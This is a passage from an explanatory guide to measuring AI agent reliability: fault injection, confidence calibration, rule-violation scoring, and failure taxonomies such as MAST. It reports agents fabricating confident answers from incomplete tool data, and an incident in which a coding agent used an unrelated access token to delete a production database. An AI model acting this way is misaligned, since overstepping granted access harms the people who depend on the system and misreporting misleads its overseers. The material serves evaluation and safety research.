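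An average makes sense if the conditions are likely to occur about equally often at the plant, and weighting them by expected frequency would be better still. The worst case suits a plant where faults are unpredictable or where handling even one badly would be unacceptable. However, adding another condition can only lower a worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so worst-case scores from benchmarks with different numbers of conditions aren't comparable.

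In one property-valuation task, the agent had to work out whether a building with 15 flats earned enough to meet a loan condition of 1.20 times its debt payments. A silent fault made the tool return records for only two flats. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed, repeated the call, got the records for all 15 and correctly found that the building fell short at 1.19. Kimi K2.5 also repeated the call, but the fault affected that call too. It then assumed that the other 13 flats were like the first two and wrongly reported that the building met the condition at 1.72. So retrying once isn't enough if the agent then guesses at the data still missing.

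Using a language model to simulate the workplace can distort agents' scores. Without any injected faults, eight agents averaged 29.3% when GPT-5.2 was the simulator, compared with 67.9% under the usual one. In some cases GPT-5.2 had invented hospital rooms or left a qualified employee off a list, and such errors act as extra, unplanned silent faults. The rankings are more stable than the scores. With Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator, 24 of the 28 pairs of agents kept their order.

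### Honest failures and invented answers

A completion rate counts a confident wrong answer, such as Kimi's 1.72, and an admission that the records were incomplete as the same failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) counts them separately. The study gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system with real databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. A run could end in a correct answer, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presents as fact. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half the rows.

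| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The 38.3% is probably too low, because this fault happened to change nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. Incomplete data often leads to a wrong number that nobody questions, which makes it more serious than permission errors, even though permission errors look worst in the table by success rate alone. Agents mostly report permission errors honestly, and an engineer can act on those reports.

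DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly about equally often, in 67.6% and 62.9% of faulted runs, but Haiku fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. A robustness ratio would not show this difference.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated in only 7.0% of runs in which they repeated a visibly failing call three or more times. After receiving incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, which suggests that they had taken the data as valid. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the tool and the timing of the fault fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when it returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

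They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the type of fault explains only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, compared with 3.8% for the model, so most of the variation comes from other factors.

Other studies also find that agents readily accept what a tool returns. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted tool results for 14 models. On average, the models adopted false content from web searches in 68.0% of cases, and it often replaced correct answers they had given without the tool. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded real tool responses and replayed them with one of 12 faults added. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data rather than crashing.

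The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research databases that programs can query. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one plausible mistake, such as a misnamed filter. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents from eight weeks of running an agent system. In four of them, a model turned material such as error logs or outdated alerts into false reports for the user, including news of software releases that didn't exist.

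In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, telling the agent to be honest cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It didn't help when data was incomplete, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Using a stronger model to supervise the agent, together with code that compared the agent's figures with the tool outputs, brought the overall rate down to 10.8%. With incomplete data, the rate only fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a sum over half the rows still matches the tool output if the agent received only those rows.

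Agents lack an independent expectation to check the data against. For example, six weeks of hourly chiller readings should contain 1,008 rows, and the scaffold can count them. How the scaffold responds to a mismatch also matters. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, agents that received a warning about a suspect value still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, and withholding the value cut it to 1.7%.

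### Tools whose interface changes

A supplier can also update a tool so that it returns the same information in a different form. The Princeton group rewrote field names, dates, times and the layout of responses. In one airline record, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. The agent should read the new definitions, adapt its calls and reach the same result. Changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit would be a fair test only if the response included the new unit, because an unlabelled change would be a silent fault.

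Scores were again near the maximum for most models, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that the disturbances they tested cover only a small part of what agents meet in use. They did not test reorganised databases, new versions of a service or shifting document layouts.

Harder changes do more damage. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added distractor tools with overlapping descriptions. On one set of 200 tasks, these changes made a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fail 45 that it had solved before. When the researchers tested each change separately, distractors did most of the harm. The changes were synthetic, but of 11 real ones that the researchers checked in Notion's and Stripe's published change logs, six matched their categories directly and three came close.

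Much of this damage can be repaired without a new model. The researchers added a program that checks each call for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure, then returns a list of errors to the model. Accuracy on the changed tools rose from 58.0% to 80.5%, while a plain second attempt reached only 61.0% in a separate run. The repair works because all 45 new failures were visibly invalid calls.

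A wrong tool description produces no such signal. In a case study of one model, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The distractors that did damage closely resembled the right tool, which makes them harder to ignore than an unrelated addition, so the two findings need not conflict.

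### Instructions in other words

To test rewording, the Princeton group had GPT-4o write five versions of every instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The agent should act exactly as it would with the original wording.

This test separated the models much more than the other two did. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid courses of action, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, a slight misreading can send the agent on a different search, and every later step builds on the result. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) also warns that a misread instruction can carry through an agent's later actions.

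The Princeton group calls it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but reworded instructions poorly. The comparison is uneven, however, because every run in the rewording test had an altered instruction, while many runs in the fault test probably contained no fault the agent could see.

Some rewordings also change the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its variants asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. A variant that dropped a detail would make a sound agent look fragile. The evidence supports the narrower claim that rewording hurts current models' performance more than brief, mostly visible faults do.

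Real users also leave things out. An engineer might write "check the chiller" without saying which one, and the agent should then ask. Xu and colleagues removed, added or falsified information in four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work and the tool descriptions. When necessary information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks in realistic software, gaps in the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the effects were more even, though incorrect procedures did slightly more harm than the other changes.

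### A new version of the model

*AgentPerturb* tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and all of them scored lower on both benchmarks under disturbance. On average, they lost 21.8% of their normal score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on undisturbed APEX-Agents tasks, but under disturbance Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%.

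A newer version of the same model can be more robust on one job and less robust on another. On APEX-Agents, GLM-5.2 lost 27.4%, compared with 40.5% for its predecessor, GLM-5.1. On Toolathlon, its loss rose from 22.1% to 55.6%, and its normal score fell from 24 to 16. Each benchmark has 25 tasks, so the drop in normal score amounts to two tasks and is weak evidence that the model got worse. The results are still reason enough not to assume that an upgrade that improves robustness on one benchmark will improve it on another.

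Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations rerun their reliability tests automatically whenever the model changes, and point out that even a small edit to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour. Replaying recorded tool responses, as AgentCheck does, would make this fairly easy for the chiller agent. The plant could run the old and new models on the same past cases, with the same timeout, renamed field and missing weeks of data.

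## Whether an agent knows it may fail, and how much harm a failure does

Plant staff can replay old cases to measure how often the chiller agent fails, but the supervisor still won't know whether this morning's diagnosis is one of the failures. If the agent's stated confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, the supervisor can check the doubtful diagnoses and let the rest through. Some failures will still go unnoticed, so staff also need to know how much damage they do.

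### Asking for a number after the run

The simplest way to get a confidence score from an agent is to ask for one. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent the full history of its run after it finished and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. The prompt listed things to consider, such as errors during the run, ambiguity in the task and the reliability of the tools. If the reply contained no usable number, the program estimated one from the count of errors.

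More elaborate methods use a second model to judge the trajectory, or a separate predictor trained on past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a predictor on features such as the model's uncertainty in the early steps and how its confidence changes during the run. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary users of the leading models can do it. Those users can't see the model's internal probabilities, a predictor needs labelled runs, and a judge adds cost and delay.

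Self-assessment is least reliable when faults are silent, because an agent that hasn't noticed missing data has no error to report. The agent also gives its self-assessment score only after it has acted. That is acceptable for a draft work order, which can wait for a supervisor, but too late to stop a refund.

### Three ways to score confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. To measure it, the evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

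calibration error = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking gives 1 and uninformative scores give 0.5. The standard definition counts a tie as half, but Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts it as zero, so an agent that keeps reporting the same confidence would score below 0.5.

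The Brier score covers both properties. With the outcome set to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Princeton version is:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

An agent gets the best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.84, while stating 95% gives 0.82. Many publications don't subtract the squared error from 1, so lower scores are better in those publications.

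Suppose two more chiller agents each diagnose 100 cases and get 80 right. Agent C assigns 80% confidence to every diagnosis. Agent D assigns 90% confidence to 70 diagnoses, 65 of which are right, and 50% to the other 30, 15 of which are right.

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − calibration error | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.88 |

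Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding what to check. Agent D's confidence is much more helpful for this, although the agent is slightly less well calibrated.

### Sending the doubtful cases to an engineer

If the plant sends agent D's 30 low-confidence cases to an engineer, the engineer will see 15 of the 20 failures. The other 70 cases contain 5 failures, so the failure rate among unchecked cases falls from 20% to about 7%. With agent C, the plant has to pick 30 cases at random, which on average catches 6 failures and leaves 14 among the other 70, so the rate stays at 20%.

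The engineer also rechecks 15 correct diagnoses, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a check costs $100, an undetected wrong diagnosis costs $1,000, and the engineer always finds the error, checking saves money on average when the chance of failure is above 10%. This rule needs good calibration because it compares the predicted chance of failure with a fixed threshold. A plant that has time for 30 checks a week can check the 30 diagnoses ranked most likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also note that this kind of use needs a good ranking but not accurate probabilities.

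### What the models' confidence is worth

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models doing best. Claude Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors.

The improvement on τ-bench looks less impressive when confidence is used to decide which answers to withhold. For most models, withholding the least confident answers would have done no more for accuracy than withholding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have gained, and only modestly. On GAIA, most models would have gained modestly.

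The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the separate scores. The last column below, which is not from the leaderboard, is the Brier score of a forecaster who knows only the agent's overall success rate p and predicts p for every task, as agent C does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) notes that such a forecaster has a calibration error near zero and an average squared error of p(1 − p).

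| Agent | Success rate | 1 − calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.380 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| First-ranked agent, GAIA | 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.784 |

GPT-5.2's confidence was worse than the constant forecast, and GPT-5.5's was barely better. Only the GAIA agent clearly beat the constant forecast. The predictability score in the Princeton totals is just the Brier score, so it can rise as an agent succeeds more often, even if the agent gets no better at flagging its own failures. A constant forecast scores 0.75 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.95 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

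Higher success rates may likewise explain part of the gain in calibration. Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents on τ-bench as severely overconfident. If stated confidence exceeded the success rate in every confidence bin, an agent's average stated confidence is its success rate plus its calibration error. On the leaderboard, that sum is about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5. All three would then have stated nearly the same confidence, and the later models would look better calibrated because they succeed more often. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training has reduced overconfidence, which fits the Claude models on GAIA better than it fits these three.

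Training can directly improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, estimate at every step of a text-based game how likely the whole attempt was to succeed, and rewarded estimates that matched the eventual outcome. Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lower confidence overall. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, in a game where only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful attempt.

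Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But the trained model mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although in a second game it did in the early steps. A chiller agent with only the first ability could hand a difficult type of fault to an engineer at the outset, but it might not notice when a routine diagnosis had gone wrong. Whether larger models share this limitation is an open question.

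### Rule violations and their severity

Confidence scores treat all failures alike. To measure harm, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read each trajectory and check it against a list of rules. On τ-bench, the rules prohibited changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and bending company policy under pressure from a customer. An agent can violate a rule in a task that otherwise succeeds. For example, if it changes the right booking for the right person without verifying their identity, the database ends up correct, but the same lapse could let an impostor change a booking.

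The first measure, compliance, is the share of tasks without a violation. The second, harm severity, covers only the tasks that have one. The judge rates severity from 0 to 10, and the program turns the rating into a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1.0 (high). If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The overall safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks)

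The leaderboard's harm score is 1 minus the average severity, so higher is better there as well.

Multiplying violation rate by severity can give the same score to two agents that a plant manager would not consider equally safe. Suppose one chiller agent commits a violation of severity 0.25 in 20% of cases, such as filing a work order without noting which readings it relied on. Another shuts down the wrong chiller, a violation of severity 1.0, in 5% of cases. Both score 0.95 (1 − 0.20 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.05 × 1.0).

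The weights are part of the problem because they count one catastrophe as equal to four clerical lapses. They also underweight mid-range harms. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 as high and give exposed personal data as an example, but the program counts anything up to 8 as medium, so leaking a customer's data normally weighs half as much as destroying it. Different weights would separate these two chiller agents, but some other pair would then tie, because any single average allows frequent small harms to offset rare large ones.

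On the leaderboard *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for example, one agent has a compliance of 0.97 and a harm score of 0.25, which means an average severity of 0.75. Given the three possible weights, at least about half of its violations must have been in the highest category. Its safety score is still 0.98, the third best of 13. Reporting the number of violations at each severity level, as Rabanser and colleagues also do for τ-bench, avoids this problem.

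Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard requirement, so that averaging doesn't hide rare catastrophes. For example, an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and has no other violations gets a safety score of 0.99. If its other three dimensions average 0.85, including safety would raise its overall score to 0.885 despite the catastrophes. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can also hide rare catastrophes.

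Recent models break the rules much less often. Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of its τ-bench runs without a violation, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for GPT-5.5. The average severity of the violations changed less, from 0.70 for Haiku to 0.63 and 0.60, but the two newer models committed so few violations that their averages are unreliable. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. They describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. However, the averages for the 13 agents on the τ-bench safety page range from 0.50 to 0.75, so the average violation there was at least medium in severity.

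### How many clean runs rule out a rare disaster

A test may show no severe failures only because it was too short. If an agent has a severe failure in a fraction r of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)^n. If r is 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 runs. An evaluator who sees about 300 runs without a severe failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

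The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the severe failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a severe failure. If none of the 100 chiller cases had a severe failure, the limit would be about 3%, which still allows up to 30 severe failures a year at 1,000 diagnoses a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs with no severe failures, or about 4,700 runs if one occurs.

The formula requires independent runs, which are hard to get. Five runs on each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, but an evaluator can learn little from them about a 27th kind of request. Running the same 100 chiller cases three times would have the same weakness. The cases also have to resemble those the agent will meet in use, because 300 clean runs in mild weather don't show how it will perform in a heatwave.

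Testing alone therefore can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Making an agent's worst actions impossible or reversible is usually more practical than trying to prove that it will never take them.

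### The deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the event to 24 April.

According to a summary on the link-collecting site Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored on the same volume.

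Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. A deletion made in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions can now also be undone for 48 hours. The same command from the same agent would do far less harm today, so a severity score depends on the systems the agent can reach as well as on the agent itself.

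Asking for the agent's confidence after the run would have been too late. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of a similar case from 2025, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The metrics can do this only if the test gives the agent a chance to do such damage. τ-bench gives its agents a fixed set of customer-service tools, with no stray token to find, and none of the seven fault types in the Princeton fault test is a rejected credential.

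A test that could have caught the PocketOS failure would need several things at once:

- a credential that stops working in the middle of an ordinary task;
- a second, more powerful credential in a file that the task gives the agent no reason to open;
- a simulated production system that accepts a deletion without asking for confirmation;
- a grader that compares the whole system before and after the run, since an agent could finish the staging task and still have destroyed production;
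- enough repetition. If the agent deletes the volume in one run out of 100, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 300 runs has a 5% chance.

Few evaluators would have thought of this exact sequence before April. A more general test requires less foresight. The evaluator blocks the agent's normal way of doing the task, leaves it a means of access that the task doesn't authorise, and records whether the agent uses it. At the chiller plant, the evaluator could revoke the agent's login to the maintenance system and leave a technician's password in the notes of an old work order. The agent passes if it reports that it has lost access.

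## Taxonomies of agent failure modes

After tests like these, the plant's engineers have to decide what to repair. If they read the chiller agent's 20 failed runs and find that it never opened the maintenance history in 12 of them, one change to the scaffold might prevent more than half of the failures. Skipping a necessary check is a failure mode, a recurring way in which an agent goes wrong. A failure taxonomy is an organised list of failure modes, defined clearly enough that different people apply them in the same way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that studies of how agents fail help a team decide what to record, which safeguards to build and where people should supervise.

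Suppose the sensor database rejects the agent's request and the agent diagnoses dirty tubes anyway. An engineer can describe this failure in four ways:

- The symptom is what the user sees, here a diagnosis with no readings behind it.
- The mechanism is how the failure came about. The agent asked for a machine number that doesn't exist, then carried on after the error.
- The location is the step and the ability involved, here the first tool call.
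- The responsibility lies with whatever someone has to change. That is the agent if it invented the number, or the database if a supplier renumbered the machines without notice.

Taxonomies differ largely in which of these they record.

### From traces to categories

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known taxonomy, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It covers teams of agents that divide a task and send each other messages. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks for running such teams. They used open coding, describing each problem in their own words rather than choosing from a prepared list. They compared each new description with earlier ones, grouped those that recurred, and stopped when further traces produced nothing new. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this work.

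The researchers then checked whether people could apply the resulting definitions consistently. Three annotators labelled the same five traces independently, discussed every disagreement, and rewrote, merged or removed failure modes. They did this three times with different traces.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) set explicit rules for merging failure labels. They combined labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, warning signs or repair. Under those rules, a timeout and a refused login would stay separate.

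Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when a failure mode is rare, because they agree on most traces simply by both answering no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their own share of yes answers but assigned them to traces at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two engineers check 100 traces for a common failure mode and then for a rare one, and each time, half of their disagreements are traces where only the first engineer answers yes and half are traces where only the second does.

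| | Common mode | Rare mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 46 | 2 |
| Both say no | 46 | 90 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Each engineer labelled six traces as showing the rare failure mode, but they had only two of those traces in common. A common convention treats kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement and anything higher as almost perfect. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) applies this convention to a kappa of 0.79. In *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), two models labelling the same traces agreed 91% of the time with a kappa of 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance.

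The MAST annotators reached an average agreement of 0.88 in their final rounds, partly because the same three people had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. On two frameworks and two benchmarks not used to develop the definitions, human agreement was 0.79, which is probably a better guide to what other users can expect.

Li and colleagues started with a much lower kappa, about 0.3 to 0.4, before they revised their instructions. A second annotator then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels, and kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on what the annotators were labelling. Finer categories tend to be harder to apply. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three recent models gave the same action and sub-action labels to only 330 of 523 matched passages.

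Reading traces is slow, so researchers usually have people label a small set and an LLM judge label the rest. OpenAI's o1, given worked examples in its instructions, matched the MAST experts on 94% of labels (kappa = 0.77). It missed 23% of the failure modes the experts had found, and about one in six of the failure modes it reported was wrong. Labeling cost an average of $1.80 per trace.

### The fourteen modes of MAST

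Cemri and colleagues used this judge to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | An agent ignores a requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying its role | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
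| | Lost history | Recent messages drop out of use | 2.8% |
| | Missing the stopping point | The team carries on when it should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent guesses at unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The team drifts from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on what others need | 0.85% |
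| | Ignored input | An agent disregards a colleague's advice | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The team stops before it has finished | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes a wrong result | 9.1% |

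The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of traces, which can each contain several failures. The inter-agent misalignment group accounts for about 32% of failures, but its largest mode, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can also occur in a single agent. Without that mode, the group's share falls to about 19%.

In one trace of information withholding, an agent operating a phone service had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and the team repeatedly failed to log in. In another run, a team of agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but broke when someone tried to play, because the reviewers had never checked it against the rules of chess.

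The same model can fail in opposite ways in different frameworks. Cemri and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 100 programming tasks in each of two frameworks that simulate a software company. In ChatDev, it missed the stopping point in 94 traces and stopped too early in one. In MetaGPT, the counts were three and 47. A team that saw only the success rates wouldn't know which problem to fix in each framework.

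### Repairing two agent teams

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people organise the team of agents, so a better model alone won't remove them. They tested this by changing the instructions or the workflow while keeping the model fixed.

In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agent had agreed. One repair rewrote the role instructions so that only a superior could end a conversation. The other changed the workflow into a loop that ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a fixed number of rounds. In AG2, where agents solve mathematics problems together, one repair added a verification section to the instructions, and the other divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

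| Test | Original | New instructions | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The headline gain of 15.6 percentage points amounts to five more programs out of 32, and most of the 32 still failed after the best repair. The researchers give no spread between runs for ChatDev, so luck may account for part of the gain. In the AG2 tests, which they ran six times, the new workflow made a statistically significant difference with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4. So design matters, and a taxonomy can suggest what to change, but the effect of a repair depends on the model.

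### A wider taxonomy from papers and bug reports

MAST includes little about what happens when the software around an agent breaks. Li and colleagues' taxonomy covers these failures as well. It draws on 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 failure episodes from bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 GitHub projects. They derived an initial list of failure types from the papers and tried it on the GitHub episodes, adding a type only when several episodes shared a mechanism missing from the list. The final taxonomy has 65 types in 16 families.

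Each episode receives separate labels for type, responsibility and location. The type records the mechanism. Responsibility lies with the agent, something outside it, or both. Location combines a stage of the work, such as planning or execution, with an ability, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

Repeated failed tool calls show why the labels are separate, since two failures that look the same to the user can need different repairs. If an agent keeps retrying without using the error message, Li and colleagues count this as the agent's failure to regulate itself, and the repair is a retry limit or better recovery logic. If the request is valid but the outside interface has changed or gone down, they count it as an external tool failure, and the repair is to monitor the interface and track its versions.

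Of the 771 GitHub episodes that arose while an agent was carrying out actions, 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself. Li and colleagues looked for fixes in a sample of 50 and found 17. Ten were for external failures, and developers made all of these fixes outside the agent. The other seven were for agent failures, and developers made four of these in the agent. The sample is small, but it suggests that labelling failures by responsibility can direct people to the right part of the system.

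Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub episodes are labeled as shared responsibility, which seems low. An agent that calls a service forty times while it is down has a fault of its own, even though it didn't cause the outage.

The papers and the bug reports contain quite different failures:

| Failure type | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or interface failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Tool misuse by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
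| Badly formatted input | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |

When a broken interface stops a program, someone is prompted to file a report. People often don't report a poor plan that leads to a mediocre answer, but researchers who study planning look for such cases. Li and colleagues therefore don't treat the gap between filed reports and research papers as a difference in how often these failures occur. A plant that based its tests only on the research papers would still be likely to neglect interface failures.

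By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the literature records belong to types without a MAST counterpart. When they inspected 50 episodes by hand, they judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, compared with 33 under the mapping. The two methods gave the same result for only 36 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain but clearly large. Every MAST mode has at least one counterpart among the 65 types, but MAST divides coordination failures more finely. The 65 types would be more useful for a plant with one agent and many tools, while both taxonomies would probably be useful for a plant with a team of agents.

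Li and colleagues also froze their list and applied it to 69 failures from later papers, 68 of which fitted an existing type. This result is less impressive because the list includes general categories for failures that the evidence doesn't describe in detail.

### Reasoning, control flow and action

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use a shorter list that suits single agents as well as teams. Its ten modes fall into three groups:

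- In reasoning failures, the agent lacks necessary information, overlooks it, relies on the wrong information or departs from its instructions.
- In control-flow failures, it stops too early, continues after finishing or repeats steps without reason.
- In action failures, it chooses an action that contradicts its reasoning, calls a tool incorrectly or meets an error while the tool is running.

This split would be a convenient starting point for the chiller agent. Engineers can often limit control-flow failures with ordinary code in the scaffold, such as a cap on identical calls. Reasoning failures may instead require different instructions, better data or another model.

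Bi and colleagues group failures differently from MAST. They classify premature termination as a control-flow failure, while in MAST it falls under verification. They classify a mismatch between reasoning and action as an action failure, while in MAST it falls under misalignment between agents. Group totals from different taxonomies are therefore not comparable, even when the underlying behaviour is the same.

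LLM judges also struggled with this list. Bi and colleagues altered 303 successful trajectories so that each contained a known failure, then gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the taxonomy and asked what had gone wrong. The models named the right mode in only 18% to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing. A tool that breaks the trajectory into parts and tries to locate the faulty step raised accuracy to between 42% and 46%. The MAST judge's 94% comes from an easier task, because that judge earned credit for every absent failure mode it correctly left out.

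### When every agent does its own job

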